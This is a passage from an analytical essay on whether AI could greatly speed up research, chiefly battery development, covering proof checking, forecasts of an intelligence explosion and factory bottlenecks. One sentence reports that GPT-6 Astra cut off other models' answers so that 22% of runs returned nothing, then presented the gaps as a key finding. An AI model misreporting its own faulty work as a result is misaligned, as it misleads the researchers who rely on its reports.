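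Announcements like these leave out the failures. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom therefore gave five models the same 68 unsolved problems, which Bloom had picked for their interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other models solved none. So with a small budget and no human help, AI still fails at most hard open problems. Even if GPT-6 Astra used its full budget of about $20,000, that would be inexpensive for two solutions by the standards of mathematics.

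AI does much better on problems that mathematicians have already solved in a few pages. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems 24 hours each for ten such problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, which uses Astra as its base model, solved nine for $1,888.

### Why mathematics moved first

A proof needs no laboratory, and a computer can check it. In the proof checker Lean, the author writes every step in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules and earlier steps. Lean checks a short proof within seconds, and nobody has to read the attempts that fail.

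Developers can also use a proof checker to train a model, by letting the model attempt a problem many times and reinforcing the attempts that the checker accepts. Later, when the model works on an open problem, the checker catches mistakes before the model builds on them, which makes very long proofs possible. The first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17.4 million lines, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

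People are much slower at checking. First Proof brought thirty experts together for two days to grade at most fifty written solutions, or more than a day of expert time per solution. Astra had produced its solutions for less than $4 each.

A proof checker also can't judge whether the formal statement matches the question people wanted to answer. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that OpenAI appointed physicists to examine the computer-checked version of an AI proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics of particle physics. The physicists affirmed that version in November, before OpenAI had released the 1,147-page written proof.

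Finding out whether a theorem is useful takes even longer. Factory planners already solve linear programs with millions of variables, so the new algorithm may change little for them. Most record-setting methods for multiplying matrices since Strassen's have had too much overhead to save time on matrices of any practical size.

### What a verdict costs in other fields

Most other research has to wait longer to find out whether an idea works. The table ranks six kinds of test, with rough times.

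| What researchers test | Time to a verdict | Main cost | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof, in a proof checker | Seconds to hours | Computing | Whether the theorem matters |
| Code, with automated tests | Seconds to hours | Computing | Whether anyone wants the program |
| A simulated material or device | Minutes to weeks | Computing | The effects of anything the simulation leaves out |
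| A synthesised sample | A day to several weeks | Materials, and laboratory staff or robots | Whether it works in a full-size cell |
| An aged battery | Months to years | Cells and testing machines | Rare faults, and wear over fifteen years |
| A product in use | Years | Often a factory, at $1 billion or more | Very little |

Even the tests near the bottom can miss a serious fault. In January 2013, regulators grounded Boeing's 787 after two of its lithium-ion batteries overheated. The airliner had passed its certification tests, and airlines had been flying it for over a year.

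A low success rate delays research far more when tests are slow. Astra solved one Erdős problem in 34, and the failures used only some computing. Suppose one new electrolyte in 34 survived a 1,000-cycle life test that took 250 days. A company that tested them one at a time could need 23 years to find the one that survived. With enough machines, it could test all 34 at once and finish in 250 days, but only if it didn't need the result of one test to design the next.

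Protein design is in the middle of the table. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that 35 of 322 laboratory-made proteins designed with GPT-6.2 attached to their targets. An 11% hit rate is useful when a laboratory can make hundreds of samples. But attaching to a target is only an early requirement for a medicine, as high conductivity is for an electrolyte.

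### Faster coding is only part of faster software

Automated tests can check code almost as quickly as Lean checks a proof, so software development should also have sped up a lot. Coding itself has sped up so much that, as Binder notes, researchers at the leading AI companies now write little code by hand.

But somebody also has to decide what to build, review the changes and fix problems, and AI may not speed up this work as much.

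Suppose that coding takes 40% of the time behind each release of a program. If AI makes the coding three times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, then:

time per release = 0.4/3 + 0.6 = 0.73 of the old time

That allows about 36% more releases. Even if coding took no time, the developers could release only 67% more. For the same reason, a faster search for materials can speed up battery development only to a limited extent.

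Developers also have to find users for new programs, and demand for new software is limited. A better battery would be easier to sell because carmakers already want one.

### The parts of research that are hard to grade

Researchers also have to choose questions, design experiments and interpret the results, and a computer can't easily mark any of this right or wrong. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on such work, using 11 tasks from its own office that ranged from making graphics to planning research. The models got about as much background as a new employee would, and had one attempt at each task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

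In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, Astra limited the length of other models' answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. The mistake did little harm because someone could fix the limit and rerun the experiment. A battery researcher who mistook the effects of a badly set charger for a finding about the battery could waste eight months of testing.

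Mantell and Stewart note that the leading models did best on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and fell short on those that needed broader judgement, such as designing informative experiments. Epoch AI has already handed part of one job to AI because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try, and Hong, Burnham and Bye expect other jobs to follow. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer models didn't pass the whole test either. None of the six models in a November round, including the two that lead Epoch AI's overall index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard.

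Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reaches the preliminary conclusion that AI can't yet automate AI research either. But a model that can't replace a researcher can still save one a lot of time. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot didn't measure how much faster either group was than people working without AI. The task also suits AI well, because anyone can check the result by running the script and timing it.

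### Patel's case that AI research comes next

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says he thinks that what happened to mathematics will soon happen to AI research. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly a couple of months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026, he would have said this was at least most of a decade away.

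The argument starts from how AI solves mathematical problems, by trying ideas persistently and combining methods from different fields. This approach solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research rewards the same skills even more than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method trains a better model. The company can test this by training a model with the method and measuring how well it predicts text outside its training data.

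Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers published it in 2017, but many of the ideas it combined were already known, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier. If AI found many such combinations early, it could fit years of progress into one. The resulting models would also be better at other work, just as the transformer was designed for translation but led to language models that are useful for far more.

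There is already evidence of a speed-up. Patel cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed most of the increase to Anthropic's own use of AI.

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has mostly automated proof and shows very little sign that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. That reply is good for AI research, if Patel is right that the field can progress without much new theory. It is weaker for fields that need new concepts. Even in mathematics, it can take a century to find out whether a conceptual breakthrough was a good one, as the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson discussed in an interview with Patel.

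Another critic, Cindy Wu, argues that most of the work lies in choosing what to measure, because a model can raise its score on a poor measure without getting better. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) suggests several measures that would be hard to cheat, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. Patel also concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, including editing the podcast's videos. The forecast depends on AI being unusually good at one kind of research, which then improves the rest.

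AI experiments also take time and computing power. A small training run may take hours, but a full-size one can take months on many thousands of chips. Patel's timetable therefore depends on small runs predicting the results of large ones, which they often do, though not always.

Other forecasters are less sure about the dates. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an explosion in AI capabilities will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

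### Does it extend to chemistry and engineering?

AI can search for overlooked combinations in chemistry, such as graphite anodes with ethylene carbonate. If Patel's forecast is right, chemists would also have much better AI for that search, even if nobody trained it specifically on batteries.

But the search is only part of the work. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that even when ideas cost almost nothing, physical tests will stay expensive unless somebody invests heavily in laboratories. Without that investment, AI will only add to the ideas waiting to be tested. They expect fields where computers can check the results to advance much faster than the rest. They all work at Google DeepMind, which builds AI for science and has no obvious reason to understate what AI can do.

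Tomašev and colleagues point to drug development, where the inflation-adjusted cost of each approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years despite better computational design and faster screening. Clinical trials are a large part of the reason. Sequencing a human genome, by contrast, has become thousands of times cheaper. So a better instrument can greatly reduce the cost of a physical test, and AI could help invent one.

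Supporters of a rapid speed-up have a stronger reply, which is that better theory and simulation would reduce the number of experiments. A battery programme alternates between designing a cell and testing it:

total time = number of rounds × (design time + test time)

Suppose a programme needs eight rounds, each with four months of design and eight months of testing.

| What AI changes | Rounds | Months per round | Total time |
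|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 12 | 8 years |
| Design takes no time | 8 | 8 | 5 years 4 months |
| Better predictions cut the number of rounds | 3 | 12 | 3 years |
| Both | 3 | 8 | 2 years |

In this example, avoiding five failed designs saves almost twice as much time as making every design instant. Predicting battery life from the first few weeks of cycling would save even more time by shortening the tests. So ranking fields by how hard it is to test an idea doesn't show how fast each can move, because engineers who understand a device well enough need only a few slow tests. Aircraft makers, for example, already try far fewer wing shapes in wind tunnels than they did before computers could simulate airflow.

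Mathematics might even speed up materials research directly. Density functional theory is the standard way to calculate a crystal's energy, and its computing time rises steeply with the number of atoms, largely because of operations on matrices. If the time grew with an exponent of 2.25 instead of 3, doubling the number of atoms would in principle multiply it by just under five instead of eight. That would require a version of the new method that is fast for matrices of practical size.

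Tomašev and colleagues accept that simulation is valuable for filtering ideas, but they would not use it to replace the final experiment. Simulations are often crude, and an AI system searching for the best score is good at finding designs that score well because of errors in the simulation. If a simulation leaves out cracking in solid electrolytes, for example, the search may well favour one that would crack in a real cell.

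Engineers can correct such errors only by comparing the simulation with real cells. They have decades of data on ordinary lithium-ion cells, so better AI will probably reduce the number of rounds for those cells first.

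## Could AI do decades of physical research in a year or two?

Batteries would probably improve faster if more good researchers worked on them. People who expect decades of progress in a year or two think AI will soon supply those researchers. They expect AI to take over AI research first and produce better AI, which would then do the work of millions of fast researchers on batteries, medicines and everything else.

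### From AI research to other technologies

AI already does much of the work at the companies that build it. According to Anthropic figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

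Whether AI research then keeps accelerating depends on what Chan and colleagues call r, the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the research effort behind it doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1, because the difficulty of finding improvements then grows faster than the AI workforce. Central estimates of r for three areas of AI research fall between 1.2 and 1.9. With r in that range and no other obstacles, AI would be improving ten times as fast about a year and a half after full automation.

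Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on other obstacles as mixed. For example, researchers have to test new ideas on scarce computing power, and a large training run can take three months or more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts the chance of a self-accelerating loop at about even.

Their argument doesn't depend on the loop, though. The cost of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run it has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together these would multiply the number of AI researchers by 25 every year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. In their conservative scenario, growth slows to fivefold a year once AI matches human researchers, which would still multiply research effort by about ten million over a decade.

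The starting number would also be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level, a single leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top AI researchers, compared with about ten million human researchers in all fields. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei expects each copy to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world may not respond that fast.

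The argument is weakest where it moves from AI research to other technologies. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI far better than people at everything might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulatory approval all take time.

### How fast do the forecasters mean?

These forecasts sound alike but differ greatly in the speed they imply.

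| Forecast | Field | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse: a century of progress in less than a decade | All technology, on average | More than 10 times |
| Amodei: 50–100 years of progress in 5–10 years | Biology and medicine | About 10 times |
| Cotra: near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two | The most advanced technologies | 50–100 times, if people would have needed a century |

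The last figure is only an example, because Ajeya Cotra doesn't say how long people would need. If they needed a thousand years, the figure would be ten times higher. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said there was a good chance of 10,000 years' worth of progress by 2050.

For batteries, it matters a great deal whether AI speeds up research ten times or a hundred times. Fifteen years passed between Whittingham's working cell in 1976 and Sony's first product. A tenfold speedup would have cut that to 18 months. A hundredfold speedup would have cut it to 55 days, but running a cell through 750 cycles at two hours each takes 62.5 days.

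Amodei gives the reasons for the biology forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay. He thinks perhaps one major discovery a year drives more than half of biology's progress, and many of these discoveries are new ways to measure or alter living things. Some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. (The battery researchers who overlooked ethylene carbonate made a similar mistake.) Amodei also thinks most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on hundreds at once.

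Amodei is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but "very skeptical" of a hundred years in one. These views are consistent if experiments have a minimum duration, even though the first rate is at least as fast as the second. Suppose a discovery takes five experiments in a row, each lasting eight months. No team will have a result for 40 months, however many teams there are, but a thousand teams could then produce a thousand results at once. Adding researchers could therefore greatly increase total progress while doing little to bring forward the first results, and someone waiting for a particular battery cares mostly about how soon it arrives.

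### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. They distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool.

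The stages also affect one another. Narayanan and Kapoor argue, as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains, that progress comes from repeated exchanges between research and everyday use, so a laboratory can't get decades ahead of its customers. *AI 2027* presents the opposite scenario, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. Lithium-ion cells fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view fairly well, since manufacturers spent twenty years making them for phones and laptops before they were cheap enough for cars.

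Cotra replies in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence with good reasons to doubt that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry itself by more than a couple of years once the technology is capable enough. AI companies are lightly regulated and eager to automate their own work, and they can take over slow suppliers. None of this applies to a carmaker deciding whether to trust a new cell, but the carmaker's caution doesn't stop an AI company, or a battery start-up with good AI, from developing the cell quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore more convincing about the years after a good cell exists than about the time it takes to design one.

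### Ideas are getting harder to find

A different objection is that research keeps needing more people to achieve the same progress. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity, meaning progress per unit of research effort, halves about every 13 years across the American economy.

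A century of progress at that rate would involve almost eight halvings, so research productivity would fall about 200-fold. Making that progress ten times faster than normal would eventually take about 2,000 times today's research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who also allow for researchers duplicating each other's work, put the requirement lower, at about 600 times. Both figures are far below the ten-millionfold increase in their conservative scenario. If AI research effort grows anything like that fast, the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas will slow progress but won't prevent a large acceleration.

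This reply is weaker than it looks, because Bloom and colleagues measure research effort for the whole economy by spending, which includes laboratories and equipment as well as salaries. If ideas are getting harder to find partly because experiments need bigger machines, AI researchers would supply only some of the extra resources needed.

AI could also push companies towards smaller improvements. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which some automation encourages firms to combine ideas from distant fields, which is risky but can lead to bigger advances. Under certain conditions, more automation has the opposite effect, because competitors also innovate faster and a winning product earns money for less time. Battery companies might then use AI researchers to improve lithium-ion cells slightly every few months instead of working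 on lithium–sulphur. The paper also cites a study of scientific publications from 1980 to 2025, in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics shrank by almost 5%.

### Adding up the time

The objection that matters most for batteries is that some steps take time no matter how many researchers there are. Suppose a project consists of steps that follow one another. If step i takes a share sᵢ of the total time and AI makes it kᵢ times as fast, then:

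new time = old time × (s₁/k₁ + s₂/k₂ + s₃/k₃ + …)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Suppose researchers on a 20-year battery project spend 30% of their time thinking, 30% making samples and 40% waiting for tests. These shares are invented for illustration.

| Speed-up in thinking | Speed-up in making samples | Speed-up in testing | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 years |
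| 100 | 3 | 1 | 10.1 years |
| Unlimited | 3 | 1 | 10 years |
| 100 | 3 | 10 | 2.9 years |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1.5 years |

Making thinking a hundred times faster and sample-making three times faster only halves the length of the project, because eight years of testing remain. Making thinking instantaneous would save another three weeks, while making testing ten times faster would save more than seven years. To finish in a year or two, the project needs both sample-making and testing to be roughly ten times faster.

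Running 60% fewer rounds of tests, with each round four times as fast, would make testing ten times as fast overall. The formula also ignores overlap between steps. A company that already makes its next samples while testing the last ones would save less time by speeding up those steps than the formula predicts.

### What bottlenecks do to a research budget

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) similarly asks how much more progress a laboratory could get for each dollar if AI became extremely good at some of the laboratory's tasks.

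The answer depends on how the research tasks combine. If two equally important tasks each have an output of 1 and one improves without limit, their ordinary average also rises without limit, but their harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the weaker task, never exceeds 2. Jones cites an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields in which the typical field behaved much like the harmonic mean. That study compared different combinations of people, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. Jones also notes that a computer can do in a minute a matrix calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

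On this assumption, and with equipment and other non-human costs at a third of the research budget, Jones derives an upper limit on how much faster progress could be:

limit = 1 / (⅔ × share of today's human tasks that people still do)²

| Share of today's human research tasks that AI takes over | Highest possible speed-up per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
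| 90% | 225 times |

So AI has to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks before a tenfold speed-up becomes possible. Reaching even these limits would require everything non-human in the laboratory, including the furnaces and testing machines, to become infinitely productive. If AI improves only half of the non-human tasks and takes over none of the human ones, progress is at most 1.44 times as fast.

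The limits would be even lower for calendar time. When tasks that use a third of the budget become free, the laboratory can spend the savings on more people and equipment for the other tasks, which is how it reaches 2.25. But if a third of a project's time disappears, the remaining two thirds take as long as before, so the project is only 1.5 times as fast.

Jones's table also gives some support to people who expect rapid progress, since the limit rises steeply as AI takes over more tasks. Bazzichi and colleagues describe a 2026 model by Davidson and others in which progress can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks, if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many research tasks AI can take over, and how soon. In mathematics or software, AI could take over almost all of them. Oettl (2026) notes in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*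 that testing a drug or a chip, by contrast, needs physical processes. Testing a battery needs them too.

Hands-on work is an obvious limit for AI without robots. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss a partial solution, in which people wearing cameras and earpieces follow an AI system's instructions. Lee, who is generally sceptical of fast timelines, agrees that this would become possible long before robots could do everything people can. A battery laboratory could use this approach to train new technicians quickly.

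Lee worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left behind the machines and textbooks, Lee thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on much of this work because doing so is profitable, and that very capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. That seems reasonable for coating electrodes or pressing powders, where a mistake wastes a few hours, but trial and error is much slower when each trial is an eight-month life test.

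### Ways around slow tests

MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for slow experiments by assuming that the delays would raise the research effort needed for a century of progress in a decade from about 1,000 to 10,000 times today's level. But this assumes that more thinking can make up for slow tests. In the 20-year example, no amount of thinking can shorten the project to less than eight years unless it also changes how the testing is done.

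They do offer reasons to think it would. Fast fields such as mathematics could raise the average even if others stood still, though that would not speed up batteries. Their better argument is that when experiments are scarce and thinking is abundant, it would be worth using the equivalent of millions of years of human research to design experiments and analyse the results. There are five main ways that this thinking could reduce the time spent waiting for results.

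**Run more experiments at once.** Suppose a new cell requires five design decisions with ten options each, and every test takes eight months. Engineers can settle the decisions one after another, or test whole groups of combinations together:

| How the tests are arranged | Cells needed | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| One decision at a time | 50 | 40 months |
| Three decisions together, then two | 1,100 | 16 months |
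| All five together | 100,000 | 8 months |

Going from five rounds to two saves two years and needs 22 times as many cells, which a large company could easily afford. Going from two rounds to one saves another eight months but needs about 90 times as many cells as two rounds. At 100 samples a day, the rate reported for one of the fastest automated laboratories, just making 100,000 cells would take almost three years. Even with unlimited cells, one full test would still take eight months.

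**AI could choose better experiments.** It can rule out most of the 100,000 combinations in advance, as it already does with electrolyte recipes. It could also learn more from each test. A pass-or-fail test can at best halve the number of possible explanations, so finding the right one among 100,000 takes at least 17 tests, however intelligent the researcher is. If each test could distinguish ten outcomes, five tests might be enough. This is a strong reason to use AI to invent better instruments, such as one that shows a dendrite forming inside a working cell. The instrument would take time to build and calibrate, so the first project to use it might not finish any sooner.

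**Make the cells age faster.** Most of the chemical reactions that wear out a resting cell speed up with heat. Engineers estimate by how much with the Arrhenius equation:

speed-up = e^((E/R) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂))

T₁ and T₂ are the normal and test temperatures in kelvin, R is the gas constant, and E, the activation energy, determines how strongly the reaction responds to heat. With an illustrative E of 50 kilojoules per mole, the equation gives these times for a cell that would normally rest at 25 °C:

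| Test temperature | Speed-up | Time to imitate 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 45 °C | 3.6 times | 4.2 years |
| 60 °C | 8.3 times | 1.8 years |
| 80 °C | 23 times | 8 months |

The hotter tests are less reliable because, at around 80 °C, the electrolyte and the protective film on the anode can start to break down in ways they wouldn't in a parked car. A small error in E can also make a large difference to the result. If the true value were 40, the 1.8-year test at 60 °C would represent just under 10 years of ageing, and a carmaker relying on it could offer a warranty its cells couldn't meet. AI could help measure E for each reaction separately and detect when a new reaction has become dominant.

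Engineers can save more time by extrapolating. The film on the anode often grows with the square root of time, so a cell that will lose 20% of its capacity in 15 years loses about 5% in the first year. A precise measurement after one year may be enough to predict the remaining loss, unless the cell has a fault that appears only later.

Heat doesn't solve the problem of testing cycle life quickly, because the test also has to move lithium back and forth. The time an ion takes to diffuse through a material rises with the square of the distance, so doubling an electrode's thickness quadruples the time. If engineers charge a cell faster than its ions can spread out, lithium can build up on the surface of the anode and damage the cell. A cell with thinner electrodes would charge faster, but it would be a different cell from the one the engineers need to test.

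**Replace tests with simulations.** In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects AI simulation and analysis to soon replace many slow steps in drug testing. Simulating a battery atom by atom can't replace ageing tests, because fifteen years would take about 2 × 10²³ of the tiny time steps that chemists use. At a million steps a second, the simulation would run for more than seven billion years, and extra computers wouldn't help much because each step depends on the previous one.

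Engineers therefore have to use simplified models that leave out individual atoms and describe, for example, only the average thickness of the film on the anode. These models can simulate fifteen years of aging in minutes, but someone still has to age the first real cells of a new chemistry to check that the simplifications hold. Simulations could then save most of the testing time on later versions.

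**Companies could skip tests and accept the risk.** Getting a medicine through American or European regulators typically takes seven to eight years, according to Amodei. He argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that even the COVID-19 vaccines should have taken about two months instead of nine. For a carmaker, a hidden fault can cost far more than an early launch would earn. In 2021 General Motors recalled all of its roughly 142,000 Chevrolet Bolt electric cars after a series of battery fires, at a cost of about $2 billion, or $14,000 a car. Suppose launching early were worth $1,000 a car. Skipping tests would then lose money on average if it raised the chance of a similarly expensive recall by more than about 7 percentage points. This estimate leaves out injuries and damage to the carmaker's reputation.

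The risk of selling a battery before knowing how well it ages is easier to accept in a product with a short life. A drone battery that lasts two years is still useful, so its maker doesn't need to prove that it would last fifteen. A carmaker could also start with a few hundred cars and offer to replace their batteries for free. It would still have to wait years to find out how well the cells age, but it could sell some of them in the meantime.

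## How quickly could factories and supply chains be built?

A cell that has passed its life tests still needs a factory. With today's methods, a company takes about three years to go from planning a factory to selling its first cells, and several more to learn to run it well. AI could probably shorten that learning period fairly soon. Forecasters who expect a much larger change mostly expect it to come from robots, because robots could build the factories, the machines inside them and more robots.

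### Starting up a cell factory

*Building Scalable EV Battery Factories* (2026), by the consultancy EFESO, describes a plan for a factory that would make 5 gigawatt-hours of cells a year, cost about €300 million and take about two and a half years to complete. Machines mix the electrode materials into a slurry, spread it on metal foil, then dry, press and cut the coated foil. Other machines wind the electrodes together, seal them in a case and add the electrolyte. The cells then go through formation, a slow first charge that creates a protective film on the anode, and rest in a warehouse before a final test. Making a car battery cell can take up to 140 steps, according to *Mastering Ramp-up of Battery Production*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer and RWTH Aachen University.

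Engineers make the first prototypes on a pilot line. They then produce trial batches on the factory's own machines until the cells are good enough to sell. During the ramp-up that follows, the factory gradually raises its output to the planned level.

Engineers judge progress mainly by yield, the share of cells that pass. Small losses multiply over so many steps:

yield = (share of cells that survive each step)^(number of steps)

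If making a battery cell takes 140 steps and one cell in 1,000 fails at each step, 87% of cells are usable, but only 50% are if five in 1,000 fail. Fraunhofer reports that new factories commonly scrap 15–30% of their production in the first years and still scrap about 10% after five years. In a factory making 40 gigawatt-hours a year, each percentage point of scrap costs about €10 million a year. Production also starts more than seven months late on average, which would cost a factory of that size over €160 million in lost profit.

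These problems take a long time to fix, partly because engineers may not notice a coating fault until formation. If each change took three weeks to show its effect, and they needed 20 changes one after another, the waiting alone would take 60 weeks. Meanwhile, managers tend to run the coating lines slowly to limit scrap, as *Opportunities for real-time process control of electrode properties in lithium-ion battery manufacturing* (2025) explains.

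### Qualification needs the factory too

The last two rounds of samples a supplier sends a carmaker have to come from series production, so the supplier has to build much of the factory before the carmaker has fully accepted the cell. This is why the financial risk is so hard to avoid.

SES AI's timetable leaves roughly five years for the sample rounds and the start of production. A new kind of cell can take longer. QuantumScape shipped its first A-samples in December 2022 and its first B-samples almost two years later.

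Safety certification is much quicker. United Nations rules require lithium cells to undergo heat, vibration, shock and short-circuit tests before transport, which usually take about two months. Countries add their own rules for car batteries. Since July 2026, for example, China has required the packs in new models not to catch fire or explode after one cell overheats. A pack that fails may need a new design, and the supplier then has to repeat some of the carmaker's tests.

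### Why Northvolt failed

The Swedish start-up Northvolt failed during ramp-up, while making ordinary lithium-ion cells. Its factory in Skellefteå produced its first cell in December 2021, according to ESS News' *Northvolt files for bankruptcy in Sweden* (2025). The company had planned to make 16 gigawatt-hours a year there, but for 2025 it hoped for just over one, as Fortune (2025) reported. BMW had already cancelled a $2 billion contract in June 2024 because of the slow ramp-up, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What does Northvolt’s bankruptcy mean for Europe’s battery ambitions?*

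Northvolt filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, just as production was improving. The company said output had doubled and yield had improved by 50% since September. But its only remaining customer, the truck maker Scania, said buying the cells was no longer financially viable, according to newmobility.news' *Northvolt discontinues production at its main plant* (2025). In May, Ackordscentralen (2025), the firm handling the bankruptcy, saw no realistic prospect of anyone taking over cell production. It later announced a sale to Lyten, an American start-up that works on lithium–sulphur cells.

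Wicke, Weymann and Neef write in *Forecasting the ramp-up of battery cell production in Europe* that Northvolt had started too many projects at once. It also lacked experience. Global Construction Review's *European battery champion Northvolt files for bankruptcy* reports that the factory used Chinese machinery that often needed Chinese staff to operate it. Better AI might have helped with the lack of experience, though probably not with the decision to expand so fast.

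Tesla and Panasonic did much better in Nevada. Tesla started building there in June 2014, and Panasonic began mass-producing cells in January 2017. By mid-2018 the factory was making cells at a rate of about 20 gigawatt-hours a year, more than any other in the world. Panasonic had already made similar cells for Tesla in Japan for years, but it didn't report a quarterly profit from its Tesla business until the end of 2019.

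Even the largest manufacturers can't always build quickly. The Chinese company CATL, the world's biggest battery maker, announced a €7.34 billion factory in Debrecen, Hungary, in August 2022. Yicai Global's *CATL’s Hungary Plant Starts Trial Production of Battery Cells* (2026) reports that trial production began in September 2026. Sina Auto's *宁德时代德布勒森工厂启动新电芯厂房试生产* (2026) gives the intermediate dates:

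| Step at Debrecen | Date |
|---|---|
| Announcement | August 2022 |
| Start of construction | Summer 2023 |
| Equipment in place | Spring 2026 |
| Permit to use the building | August 2026 |
| Trial production on the first two lines | 22 September 2026 |

Construction and installation took almost three of the four years, so abolishing every permit would have saved at most about a third of the time. The planned capacity is 100 gigawatt-hours a year, but the factory's ability to make cells in volume is still unproven. *CATL liefert aus China statt aus Debrecen* (2026) reported in June that the project was behind schedule and that Mercedes-Benz was getting the batteries for a new electric van from China instead.

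Many announced factories never open. Wicke and colleagues estimate that companies will build only 54–75% of the European capacity they have announced for 2030. Delayed and cancelled projects already account for more than 700 gigawatt-hours of annual capacity.

### Mines and refineries

A new cell can also need materials that nobody produces in large enough quantities. The IEA found in 2021 that mining projects had taken an average of more than 16 years from discovery to first production, most of it spent on exploration and studies before construction. Lithium projects were faster, taking about four years in Australia and seven in South America. Refineries can also take years. The Chinese company Tianqi began building a lithium refinery at Kwinana in Western Australia in 2016, and it first produced battery-grade material in 2022.

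How much the supply of raw materials matters depends on the battery's recipe. A lithium-metal cell that starts with all its lithium in the cathode needs no more lithium than an ordinary cell, so existing mines could supply it. But one of the best-known solid electrolytes is about 12% germanium by weight. If that electrolyte made up 15% of the weight of a 300 watt-hour-per-kilogram cell, a 60-kilowatt-hour car battery would contain 3.7 kilograms of germanium. The world refines roughly 200 tonnes of germanium a year, enough for about 54,000 cars, and nearly all of it is a by-product of zinc and coal. Chemists can avoid such problems by rejecting scarce elements early, as Microsoft did with several costly ones in its search for an electrolyte.

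### Old machines or new ones

A new cell reaches the market much faster if existing machines can make it. A manufacturer can try a new electrolyte additive on a line that is already running and compare the yield with last week's. It still has to satisfy its customers, but it already has trained workers, spare parts and years of data. Factorial chose this route, unlike QuantumScape. Factorial argues that yield is a better sign of readiness than energy density. This argument serves its own interests, but it fits what happened at Northvolt.

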